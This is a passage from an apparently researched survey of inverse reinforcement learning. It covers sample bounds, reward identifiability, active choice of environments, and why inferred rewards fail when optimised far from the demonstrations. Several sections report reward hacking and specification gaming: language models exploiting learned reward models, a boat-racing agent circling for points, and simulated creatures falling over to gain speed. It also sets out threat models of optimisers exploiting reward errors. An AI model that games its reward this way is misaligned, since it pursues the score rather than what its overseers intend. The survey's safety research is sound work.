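They conclude that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. But their guarantee for exploration applies only if ε is at most 1/(T⁹S⁶A⁶). With 10 steps, 20 states and five actions, that limit is 10⁻²¹, which is far more accuracy than anyone could use. Like the other bounds, this one is mainly useful for showing how the required exploration grows.

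Zhao and colleagues also consider a learner that has only the expert's own episodes and does not explore. With enough episodes, the estimated rewards are accurate for the expert's policy. The number needed grows with T³S²/ε², without the factor of A that appears when the learner explores. For any other policy, the bound also depends on how well the expert's episodes cover the states and actions of that policy. If the policy takes an action that never appears in those episodes, there is no guarantee.

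### When there are too many states to visit

A driver or a helicopter pilot faces far too many states for any of these algorithms. One way to generalise between states is to assume a linear decision process, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that under this assumption, the number of samples of the expert's behaviour needed to estimate the feasible set must still grow at least in proportion to S, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask about any state. If the learner already knows the expert's policy, it needs at most on the order of T⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploratory episodes, which doesn't depend on S.

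Lazzati and colleagues therefore changed the task. They grade each proposed reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under it:

gap(r) = max over π of J(π, r) − J(π_E, r).

A gap of zero means the reward is feasible. The CATY-IRL algorithm checks whether a proposed reward's gap is small enough, without listing every feasible reward. With linear rewards, the expert's return depends only on the average features in the demonstrations, so the learner doesn't need to know the expert's action in every state.

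CATY-IRL needs on the order of T³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes when the learner treats each state separately, which matches the lower bound for the task up to logarithmic factors. In a linear decision process, it needs on the order of T⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε². Ignoring logarithms and constants, the linear figure is smaller once S√A exceeds dT. With 50 features (d), 100 steps (T) and five actions (A), this happens at about 2,200 states (S).

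Lazzati and colleagues also proved the same lower bound for reward-free exploration, in which a learner explores first and finds out afterwards which reward to optimise. Judging any reward someone might propose takes about as much exploration as preparing to optimise any of them. Expert-competitive methods avoid this global search.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, obtained the same rates for experts whose return falls short of the best by an amount within a known range. For learners that have only recordings, the bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest combination of state and action that the recorded behaviour produces. If that combination comes up once in 1,000 episodes, the bound is 1,000 times larger than if it came up in every episode.

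Grading makes large problems manageable, but a reward of zero everywhere still gets a perfect grade.

### What more exploration leaves open

Exploring one environment more thoroughly locates the boundaries of the feasible set more precisely, but it does not make the set small. Suppose the left path at a fork gives a reward of 0.2, while the right path leads to a room with probability q and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the expert always goes left, the reward in the room can be at most 0.2/q.

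If the learner tries the right turn 100 times and finds that q is between 0.4 and 0.6, the upper limit is between 0.33 and 0.5. If it tries the turn 10,000 times and finds that q is between 0.49 and 0.51, the limit is between 0.39 and 0.41. But however many times it tries the turn, the room could still be worth anything from −1 up to that limit.

In their 2021 paper, Metelli and colleagues get around this by assuming that every reward that fits the expert in the original environment also fits the expert in the new one. They consider this assumption unavoidable in their setting because the expert's choices don't show how much worse the other actions are. The assumption fails at the fork with two doors once someone blocks the left path.

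They also report a case where the inferred reward transferred to changed environments. The expert's data came from a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle in the central cell that pushed the agent back 80% of the time. When they lowered that probability to 50%, 20% or zero, a policy cloned from the expert did worse the more the grid changed, while a policy trained on the inferred reward became optimal. But they used rewards that depended only on the state, and their algorithm picked the reward with the largest gap between the best action and the next best. These choices helped to select one reward from the feasible set, which exploration alone could not have done.

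### Watching the expert in other environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proposed another remedy, observing the same expert in several environments.

A simple case shows how much choosing the environment can help. Suppose the learner knows that one outcome is worth 1 and another −100, and wants to find a door's value, which lies between them. It sets up an environment where one action leads to the door and the other leads to the good outcome with probability p and the bad one otherwise. With p = 0.5, the gamble is worth −49.5 on average, so an expert who picks the door values it at −49.5 or more. Each well-chosen p halves the remaining range, so 10 environments narrow it from 101 points to about 0.1. No number of demonstrations at the original fork could do the same. The learner needs the two known outcomes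 because choices alone don't reveal the scale of the rewards.

Amin, Nan Jiang and Singh returned to the problem in 2017, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. As Villin and colleagues summarise it, a learner that chooses the tasks can identify the reward if it sees the expert's policy in each one. If an adversary chooses the tasks, the learner still makes only a limited number of mistakes.

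The earlier guarantee that two environments are enough for a noisily rational expert holds only if the environments satisfy a rank condition and the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. The rank condition either holds or fails, but with a finite number of demonstrations, how much the environments differ also matters. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) captures this difference with principal angles, which measure how closely the ambiguities left by two environments overlap.

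In two dimensions, we can picture the reward as a point on a plane that each environment's demonstrations confine to a narrow strip. If each strip extends 0.01 to either side of its centre line and the two cross at right angles, the reward lies within about 0.014 of the crossing point. If they cross at an angle of one degree, it could be more than 1.1 away. Both pairs of environments pass the all-or-nothing test, but the second pair is nearly useless without far more data.

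Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give two sufficient conditions for transfer. An inferred reward transfers to any new transitions if it comes from at least two experts who share a reward and act under sufficiently different transitions. A reward inferred from a single expert can also transfer if the new transitions differ only locally from the old ones.

Potential shaping shows why small changes are easier. In the earlier example, the shaped reward adds 5 for turning right and subtracts 5 at the doors. Before shaping, the better door is worth 0.9 and going left is worth 1. If the right turn now misses the doors 1% of the time, turning right is worth 0.94 under the shaped reward, so the learner still correctly goes left. If it misses them 5% of the time, turning right is worth 1.1 under the shaped reward, so the learner wrongly turns right.

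### Choosing the next environment

Most learners can't design an environment for every question, but they may have a list of environments to choose from. A robotics lab can easily change an object's mass or position, whereas each demonstration requires a skilled operator. Villin and colleagues study this case. They assume a noisily rational expert whose noise level is known and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the learner picks an environment, watches m demonstrations there and refits the weights.

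An environment is informative about a reward weight if changing that weight would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there. Villin and colleagues measure this by the curvature of the best achievable return as the weights vary, and add up the information over the rounds. They then compare the information each environment would provide with what the learner has already gathered.

For example, suppose a driver's reward has one weight for hills and one for traffic, and the learner has 100 units of information about hills but only 1 about traffic. An empty mountain road would add 5 units about hills, and a flat city street would add 0.5 about traffic. Relative to what the learner has, these are gains of 0.05 and 0.5, so it chooses the city street. The gain also limits how badly the current reward can do:

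loss in environment P after k rounds ≤ g_k(P) × β_k²,

where g_k(P) is the largest relative gain that P offers in any direction and β_k² limits the squared error in the weights, scaled by the information so far. The environment with the most left to teach is therefore also the one with the weakest guarantee.

The learner would need the true weights to calculate the gains exactly. Its own estimates are unreliable at first, so it begins with a warm-up in which it takes the environments in turn. After that, it always picks the one with the largest estimated gain.

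If the warm-up takes up no more than half of the n rounds and m is not too large, the worst loss over the whole list is, up to logarithmic factors, at most on the order of

d⋆ × d_U / (nm).

Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal together, and d⋆ is a related quantity that accounts for how much the expert's behaviour varies. The number of environments does not appear in this guarantee, but it would replace d_U if the learner simply cycled through the environments. With 1,000 mostly redundant environments and 10 directions to learn, active choice makes the guarantee 100 times better.

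The guaranteed maximum length of the warm-up does grow in proportion to the number of environments. The information required before the second phase also grows with the fourth power of T. The learner can't calculate how long the warm-up must be, because that depends on the true reward. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget.

For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, which measures how much behaviour in that environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. Only adding a suitable environment to the list can reduce this term.

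The experiments support choosing environments actively, but not the long warm-up. In the small random decision processes described earlier, the learner had 10 environments to choose from. When the environments all revealed the same information, every method performed similarly. When they were all equally different from one another, the two-phase method chose them about equally often, and its worst loss in new environments was only 7% lower than that of cycling through the environments in turn. When some differed more than others, it was 30% lower. The version without a warm-up lowered it by 36% and concentrated on environments that were either similar to many others or very unlike the rest.

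The maze result, in which 20 demonstrations were as effective as 100, also came from the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The two-phase method matched that version after about 60 demonstrations. It is also unclear whether the theory explains these gains, because active choice has the better guarantee only if there are more environments than directions to learn. The rewards had a separate weight for each state-action pair, so there were 100 weights for 10 environments in the small processes and 245 weights for 100 mazes.

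These results count only demonstrations. The method has to work out the best policy in every environment it uses, so a learner that doesn't know the transitions also needs data to learn them.

### Choosing where the expert starts

With a single environment, the learner can still choose where each demonstration begins. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) study this in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for a learner that knows the transitions. The learner starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration from a noisily rational expert. It then requests a demonstration from the starting state it expects to be most informative.

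The most informative demonstration depends on the learner's aim. Reward-EIG selects the demonstration expected to reveal most about the reward, while PAC-EIG selects the one expected to reveal most about whether the learner's current policy makes serious mistakes. Once the learner knows that one action is worse than another, PAC-EIG doesn't request demonstrations to find out how much worse, but Reward-EIG may.

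Collecting demonstrations wherever the expert's actions are hard to predict can reveal nothing about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind in a grid with a jail that nobody can leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert chooses at random. The method selected the jail every time and gained no information, while both of the team's own methods found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. Random behaviour can still be informative in other settings, as Villin and colleagues showed with unsolvable mazes.

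One version of PAC-EIG gives more weight to states that the learner's policy visits. In a 10 × 10 grid where episodes could begin in only two places, it often reached zero loss within 50 queries, each of which revealed a single action. Reward-EIG did clearly worse on this measure. In an 8 × 8 grid where episodes could begin anywhere, the two approaches performed about equally well. Learning the whole reward is thus close to learning a good policy when the learner may have to act from anywhere, but it wastes queries when the learner only has to act from a few places.

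Bajgar and colleagues also prove that PAC-EIG eventually finds a policy whose loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Their bound on the expected number of queries is extremely loose. It is about 1.5 trillion for a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's noise level from the experiment, and ε and δ both 0.1. The guarantee covers only the policy. If two rewards would always lead the expert to the same choices, no starting state can distinguish them, and their relative probability stays the same as in the learner's prior.

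### Search and cost by aim

The rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and they count different things.

| Aim | Search needed | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Match the expert in the same environment | Practice from the expert's states | Interactions polynomial in T and in the logarithm of the numbers of candidate policies and rewards |
| Estimate every reward that fits the expert | All states and actions within reach | T³S²A/ε² simulator samples |
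| Judge proposed rewards in a linear decision process | Exploration that covers all d features | T⁵d²/ε² episodes |
| Find a reward that works across a list of environments | Demonstrations in environments that reveal different parts of the reward | d⋆d_U/ε demonstrations, once the warm-up is over |
| Find a reliable policy when the transitions are known | Demonstrations from well-chosen starting states | At most S²A⁷/(δε²) queries, for a fixed discount factor and noise level |

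## What happens when an inferred reward is optimised far from the demonstrations

IRL tends to correct errors in the reward while it is running. If a proposed reward overrates some part of the environment, the learner goes there, the expert's recordings contain nothing similar, and the next proposal lowers the reward for that part. This correction stops when training ends, so if someone trains a new policy on the final reward, perhaps for another robot or a changed environment, there is no reward player to correct the errors that remain.

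### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose the expert's route is worth 1, the learner's estimate of it is exact, and 100 other routes are all worth 0. The learner's estimates for those routes are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of these routes has only a 2.3% chance of looking better than the expert's, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of them does. If that happens, a learner that picks the route with the highest estimate leaves the expert's route and earns nothing.

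About half of the estimates are too low, but these errors do no harm here because the learner ignores those routes. The overestimates attract it, and a wider search finds larger ones:

| Other routes | Average of their highest estimate | Chance that one looks better than the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | Over 99.9% |

The danger depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between routes. If the 100 other routes were worth −1 instead of 0, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 0.3%.

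A test on recorded data would barely detect the problem. Suppose the other routes make up 1% of the recordings, in equal shares. The average squared error over all the recordings is then 0.0025, which looks excellent. A single overrated route makes up only 0.01% of the data, but after optimisation the learner takes it every time. Its weight has grown by a factor of 10,000, which is the coverage coefficient of the new policy. More recordings of the expert's usual route would lower the average error without correcting the reward estimate for the overrated route.

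### Retraining on rewards from demonstrations

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward inferred by IRL can train a new policy from scratch. The researchers ran a GAIL-based method on 100 demonstrations from each of several simulated robots, kept the final reward and trained a fresh policy on it in the same environment. On Ant, the new policy ended with a negative return under the true reward. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, it stopped improving before reaching the expert's level.

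They attribute this to the small policy steps that make GAIL-like methods practical. Unlike dual algorithms, these methods never test whether a reward can train a good policy from scratch, because each reward only has to improve the current policy. By the end of training, that policy no longer behaves like an untrained one, and the reward may have lost the information that an untrained policy needs.

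The improved version, IRL++, makes three main changes. It stores behaviour from all the earlier policies, so the reward still accounts for old mistakes. It trains five policies and five reward networks in parallel and averages the rewards. It also restarts the policies at random, often at first and then less often, which exposes the reward to the behaviour of inexperienced policies again but requires some extra training.

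Sapora and colleagues measured how closely the inferred reward followed the true one in states the learners visited. With five learners, the correlations were:

| Method | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.14 |
| With a larger reward network | −0.02 |
| With stored behaviour | 0.43 |
| With random restarts | 0.63 |
| All the changes | 0.67 |
| All the changes except restarts | 0.25 |

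Restarts made the largest difference and a larger network did not help, so the main problem seems to be which states the reward was trained on rather than how complicated a reward the network can represent. Even at the best correlation, a linear relationship explains only about 45% of the variation, and these figures don't cover states that none of the learners visited.

Retraining on the improved reward worked much better but could still be slow. The full method, EvIL, therefore adds potential shaping to speed up learning. It trains a policy with each of many versions of the potential and favours the versions that lead to faster learning. With 64 versions in each of 300 generations, this takes 19,200 training runs. For Hopper and Walker, each run covered only the first fifth of training, but the total is still equivalent to 3,840 full runs. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that on a real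 robot this would take more training than it saves. The method makes sense when a simulator can do the exploration in advance.

They then retrained policies in changed environments. In one test, each of the learner's actions had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. In another, they made 10 variations of each robot, with different body-part lengths and joint ranges. EvIL did better than IRL++ in both tests, and IRL++ did better than cloning. EvIL calculates the shaping terms from the states the learner enters, so they cancel out even when the transitions change. However, shaping speeds up learning under the inferred reward whether or not that reward is right. The tests also kept the same basic task, so they do not show what would happen if the robot encountered something whose value the demonstrations had never revealed.

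A reward can fail in this way even when the expert's states come with correct reward labels. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward to the true rewards that an expert received in a small grid, which is more information than demonstrations provide. The fitted reward closely matched the true one in that grid but depended on a misleading pattern. In a new grid, it would send a learner to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of zero.

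### Retraining on rewards from preferences

Rewards inferred from preferences can fail in a similar way. The learner shows someone pairs of short recordings and asks which is better. The answers can reveal that one poor outcome is worse than another, which the learner could not find out by watching an expert who avoids both.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this on the HalfCheetah task in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They recorded a policy as it trained on the current inferred reward. A program compared pairs of 50-step segments from these recordings according to the true reward, with some noise, and the algorithm updated the inferred reward to fit 2,000 such comparisons. The researchers then froze the inferred reward and trained new policies on it. They varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps and ran 50 retrainings for each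 length.

The original policy improved with more practice, but the retrained policies got worse. The number of comparisons stayed the same, but a well-practised policy supplied mostly high-scoring segments. McKinney and colleagues suggest that these segments gave the learned reward too little information about how to get from bad running to good running. A new policy starts by running badly, so it would get poor guidance early in training. Unlike in the example with 100 routes, a policy can get stuck this way even when the reward has no false peak.

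In a second experiment, the researchers did find false peaks. The environment was a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms connected by a narrow gap, and the true reward favoured staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room. With a single reward network, some retrained policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Poor search can't explain these failures, because the researchers calculated the retrained policies directly from each inferred reward. The networks had assigned falsely high rewards to places the data hardly covered.

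Averaging five networks solved the problem in this grid, and every retrained policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging can work because it shrinks independent errors. In the earlier example, if five networks make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the chance that one of the 100 routes looks better than the expert's falls from 90% to about 0.04%. But networks trained on similar data may make the same errors. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the chance only falls to about 39%.

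Longer practice did not always cause harm. In a simpler 10 × 10 grid, the inferred reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps by a standard distance measure, but the retrained policies did not get noticeably worse. An error in the inferred reward makes a policy worse only if it changes which action is best.

### Scoring unfamiliar answers from language models

A language model can produce far more answers than people can score, so its reward model often has to score text unlike its training data. Evidence from demonstrations and evidence from preferences suggest different sources of error.

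A common way to infer a reward from demonstrations is to train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's answers from the language model's, then use its output as the reward. Sun and van der Schaar warn that the classifier may learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. If the demonstrator favours certain verbs or a certain layout, the language model can raise its score by copying these habits.

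Their remedy is to fine-tune the language model on the demonstrations first, then have the classifier compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's. Because the two models are closely related, this removes many irrelevant differences between the sets of answers. However, it assumes that whatever fine-tuning changed was an improvement and that going further in the same direction will improve the answers again.

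The researchers tested this by generating many answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward, which they describe as a stress test. GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model. The selected answers won 68% of comparisons and lost 18% on questions about harmlessness, and won 93% and lost 3% on questions about helpfulness. But GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The models tested were GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, both far weaker than the models of 2026. The results therefore do not show how well the remedy works when a much more capable model searches for high scores.

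McKinney and colleagues cite two earlier findings about rewards learned from preferences. Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to write summaries and found that a model could learn to exploit its reward if training went on too long. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately among higher-scoring answers. This is particularly damaging because optimisation moves the language model towards the answers whose reward is least reliable.

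### Treating the reward as evidence

If a reward is unreliable in new situations, the learner can treat it as a clue to the true reward instead of a definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for handwritten rewards. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward isn't a useful guide to it.

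Their method asks which true rewards would have led her to write the reward she did. It assumes that

P(r̃ | r*) is proportional to exp(β × J(π̃, r*)),

where r̃ is the written reward, r* the true one, and π̃ the behaviour that r̃ produces in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. The formula involves only behaviour in the training environment, which contained no lava. A true reward that penalises lava therefore explains her choice as well as one that ignores it, and the robot remains unsure.

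One way to approximate the calculation is to run IRL. The robot works out what it would do in the training environment under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations. The method therefore applies naturally to an inferred reward, which also comes from behaviour in a limited set of states.

The robot then has to plan while uncertain about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it draw a set of possible rewards and choose the route that does best in the worst case. Planning for the average of the possible rewards would not make the robot cautious, because the result is the same however widely the possibilities vary around it.

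Suppose a robot's reward falls by 1 with each step. It can take a short route of six steps, two of them over an unfamiliar surface, or a long route of 10 familiar steps. The robot is uncertain whether each step on the surface adds −5, 0 or 5 to its reward. On average, the short route gives −6, which is better than the long route's −10. In the worst case it gives −16, so a cautious robot takes the long route. This is wise if the surface is lava. If the surface is harmless, the cautious robot gets 4 less reward than it could have, and if each step on the surface adds 5, it gets 14 less.

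*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose possible rewards vary little. This aim, as described, rules out uncertain gains as well as uncertain losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect the robot will eventually need to ask the designer about such cases.

Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, because adding a constant to a reward can change which option has the best worst case. The researchers tried several and got the best results by comparing each route with the robot's typical behaviour in training. When unsure, the robot then behaves roughly as it did in training, which works only if that behaviour is still possible and safe.

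The method was tested in small grids where lava covered 5% of the test environment and was absent from training. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Lava had to receive one of these labels, so a robot that trusted the label could not tell that the square was unfamiliar.

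The method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and it can protect the robot only if one of these is the true reward or close to it. For example, if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would describe the designer's preferences well.

### Averaging the rewards that fit

For expert demonstrations, the corresponding uncertainty is the feasible reward set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to choose from this set. A learner can pick any feasible reward and hope it is the right one. It can minimise its worst possible loss, which may be too cautious and hard to compute. Or it can minimise its average loss over the set, the option they develop.

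A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. To minimise the average loss, the learner therefore only has to find the average, or centroid, of the feasible rewards and plan with that.

The average depends on which rewards it includes. The feasible set is unbounded, so the researchers must impose limits. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 makes some policies optimal for more of the possible rewards than others, so Lazzati and Metelli choose limits that give every deterministic policy equal weight.

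For an expert who always acts optimally, the estimated centroid assigns 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in each state the expert visited. In states that do not appear in the data, it assigns 1/A to each of the A available actions. For a noisily rational expert who reaches every state, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability. This is the same trivial estimator that Rawat and Rust criticised, but here it is justified as an average.

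The estimate needs no interaction with the environment. If the expert reaches 50 states, each in at least 1% of episodes, about 690 demonstrations are enough for a 95% chance of recovering the optimal expert's centroid exactly. Planning with the exact centroid also gives an optimal policy in the original environment if the assumption about the expert is correct.

In new environments, averaging removes false peaks, but the learner still doesn't know the true reward in unfamiliar states. With five actions, every action in an unfamiliar state gets 0.2, whether it leads into lava or across harmless ground. At the blocked fork, the learner would have no reason to prefer either door. It would accept a dangerous detour as readily as a safe one if both led back to familiar states equally quickly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected planning with an average for this reason.

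The centroid also assigns value to the expert's actions rather than to their results. Lazzati and Metelli tested it in 10 × 10 grids where the arrow actions worked in reverse after training. The learner still tended to repeat the expert's actions. If the expert had pressed "right" to reach something on the right, the learner would now move away from it. The experiments do not measure the resulting loss, because they compared the learner with a policy designed to mimic the expert's behaviour, not with a known goal. The method also treats each state separately, which limits it to small environments.

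### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Another approach gives each state and action a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) does this for rewards that are themselves random, such as those from a feeding port that sometimes dispenses nothing. Unlike uncertainty about what a port contains, this uncertainty remains after any number of visits.

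Their method compares whole distributions of returns instead of averages, so it can detect when an expert avoids variable rewards. In a 5 × 5 grid, the expert chose a goal with a reliable reward over one with a variable reward in nine of 10 demonstrations. The method located both goals and detected the variation at the second. A Bayesian method that matched only averages missed the variation and assigned falsely high rewards to one corner of the grid, an error of the kind a new policy might exploit.

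They also tested their method on simulated robots that suffered occasional large penalties for risky movement. The method learned from 10 demonstrations without practice. On HalfCheetah it scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for cloning. On Hopper it scored 886, compared with 892 for the expert and 346 for cloning. These tests used the same environments as the demonstrations, so they do not show whether the inferred distributions would be reliable elsewhere.

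The network's uncertainty estimates may be unreliable far from the demonstrations. During training, all the states come from the demonstrations, although the learner tries its own actions in them. The method initially assumes that rewards follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), but the training objective applies this assumption only in the recorded states. Elsewhere, the network's output depends on how it extrapolates, so it may give a narrow range for a reward even where it had no training data.

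Caution about random rewards can reduce the average reward a learner gets. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 0 10% of the time and 2 otherwise. A learner that cares only about the worst 10% of outcomes chooses the first option and gives up 0.8 on average. That is correct if the expert would make the same choice, but wasteful otherwise.

### A reward that people can inspect

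The remaining proposal aims to find errors in the reward before anyone optimises it. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest learning a reward directly from expert data, without also training a policy. A model scores how closely a state resembles the expert's states, and a separate function converts this score into a reward, so people can adjust the reward without retraining the model.

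Automated systems would then search the reward for flaws. Some would try to construct states that score higher than they should, while others would look for regions that the data and earlier tests had missed. People would review the most important findings, and each correction would have to pass tests for unintended side effects. In the paper's toy example, an audit finds and removes one false peak. The paper reports no performance results.

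Such an audit has to search at least as well as the learner that will later use the reward. If one state in a million has a falsely high reward, checking 100,000 states at random gives about a 10% chance of finding it. A learner that seeks higher rewards may find it much sooner. The proposal therefore includes systems that look for high scores, though they would also need to cover the environments where the learner will use the reward.

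Correcting a flaw in the inferred reward can also be difficult. Methods that compare each state with stored examples allow local corrections but struggle with complicated inputs such as images. Deep networks handle those inputs better, but changing one state's score may alter the scores of others.

For states without data, the proposal assumes that less familiar states are less desirable. Malomgré and Simoens note that without examples of bad behaviour, such states are "only implicitly negative". The reward may therefore penalise a useful new shortcut as heavily as a new hazard. They suggest limiting this problem by using the reward as a potential, which guides the learner towards expert-like states without changing the best policy for its main task. An error in the inferred reward would then mostly slow learning. However, the main task would need a separate reward, and the safeguard would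 not apply where they propose using the inferred reward as a hard penalty to control an unsafe policy.

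## Whether staying near demonstrations makes learning safer

Interaction in the real world can be unsafe as well as slow, as Ren and colleagues point out, so a method that needs less of it might also be safer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Exploration can cause harm.
2. The states in the demonstrations are safe.
3. Local search keeps the learner near those states.
4. Local search is therefore a safer way to learn than global search.

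### Fewer trials, but not always safer ones

Exploration can cause physical harm only when it happens in the physical world. It caused Abbeel and Ng's helicopter to crash, but a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damage. In a simulator, expert resets reduce the computation needed for practice. The resets that Swamy and colleagues rely on are also easiest to use in simulators, where exploration is already physically safe.

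The demonstrated states may be safe only for someone with the expert's skill. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a learner who can't walk a tightrope as well as the expert. A recording of the expert contains no falls, but a beginner who starts practising in the middle of the rope will fall at once. Even for the expert, a lack of recorded accidents is limited evidence of safety. If 100 recordings contain no accidents, the true accident rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence.

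Local search also doesn't keep the learner in the expert's states. MMDP and NRMM start each practice episode there, but the learner then takes a random action and follows an unfinished policy. Suppose the learner on the cliff from the earlier example has three actions, one of which steps off the edge. The random action then makes it fall in a third of its practice episodes, however good its policy becomes. A learner that follows its own policy from the usual start falls less often as it improves.

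The binary tree shows the same problem. The backward search needs only 420 interactions for 20 steps, but it takes every wrong turn off the expert's path once, so if one of those turns would break the robot, the search will break it. With the same 420 interactions, a learner could follow 21 random paths from the root. These would almost certainly miss a danger one wrong turn from the end of the expert's path, though they might run into dangers elsewhere.

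The expected number of accidents is the number of trials multiplied by the risk of each. A million interactions with an accident risk of one in 10 million lead to 0.1 accidents on average, while ten thousand interactions with a risk of one in 1,000 lead to 10. Local search can therefore be more dangerous when the expert works close to hazards, as surgeons and climbers do, and safer when the hazards are far from the expert's route.

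Pessimistic methods fit the safety argument better than resets do, because they discourage the learner from trying actions that the data don't cover. HyPE corrects overrated actions by trying them, which is acceptable for a robot arm that stacks foam blocks but not for a surgical robot.

### The opposing argument

Even if local search makes practice safer, it might make the finished system more dangerous:

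1. A capable system will meet or create situations that nobody demonstrated.
2. The inferred reward is poorly constrained in those situations.
3. Strong optimisation exploits errors in the reward.
4. A system that learned only near the demonstrations may therefore cause serious harm later.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations in the real world, where an agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Most new states are harmless variations, such as a familiar road in slightly different light. The worrying ones differ in a way that affects what the agent should do. A system that makes plans no person would think of can create such states itself, and it has more room to do so when designing a city than when driving between two points.

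How well demonstrations constrain the reward depends on what the learner assumes. If it assumes that roads share features which drivers value consistently, the reward can generalise to new combinations of those features. Suppose recorded trips show that drivers value each kilometre of hills at −2 and each kilometre of heavy traffic at −1. A new road with three kilometres of hills and two of traffic then gets −8, although nobody has driven on it. But if the new road also has a toll and no recorded road had one, the trips contain no information about how drivers value tolls. An engineer could tell the learner that people dislike paying, but would have to think of tolls in advance, and the designer in the earlier lava example did not think of lava.

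There is plenty of evidence that optimisers exploit errors in their rewards. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases with handwritten rewards. A learner trained to score points in a boat-racing game circled repeatedly to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures meant to walk grew long legs and reached a high speed by falling over. Inferred rewards can fail in similar ways, but a route planner that chooses among existing roads can exploit fewer of the errors than a system that can change its surroundings.

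### Whether a wider search in training would help

Exploring the whole environment during training would expose the system to most situations before anyone relies on it. But as with the two doors at the fork, this would teach the system the consequences of its actions, not what the expert wants.

Knowing the consequences is still useful, because a system that can predict that a plan will start a fire can reject the plan, provided it has already learned that people don't want fires. A wide search can also expose errors in the reward. If the reward overrates some distant state, the learner may go there during training, and someone can then correct the error. If the learner instead stops searching once it matches the expert, the error may remain until a stronger optimiser finds it.

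The reward player in IRL lowers the reward for a new state because the expert was never there, whether the state is good or bad. If a person looks at the state instead, they can judge whether it is good. The new information about preferences then comes from the person, and the search only helps choose what to ask about.

The danger in the opposing argument arises mainly when a system searches narrowly in training and widely afterwards. A system that also stays near the demonstrations after training is less likely to reach the overrated state. This suggests limiting what the system does once it is in use, and researchers have proposed several ways to do so.

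### Imitating within limits

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between imitating people and maximising a reward. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

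A q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as the base distribution. If people would cause a certain harm once in 1,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behavior would cause it at most once in 100. Expected harm of any kind is also at most 1/q times its level under the base distribution. These limits hold however wrong the reward is, because they come from the base distribution.

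Carey studied quantilizers whose base distribution comes from human demonstrations. The true reward is the sum of a visible part, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden part. Suppose the hidden part never adds to the reward and costs the demonstrators at most k on average. A quantilizer's true reward is then, on average, at least its visible reward minus k/q. For example, with k = 2 and made-up visible rewards:

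| What the agent copies | Average visible reward | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed average total |
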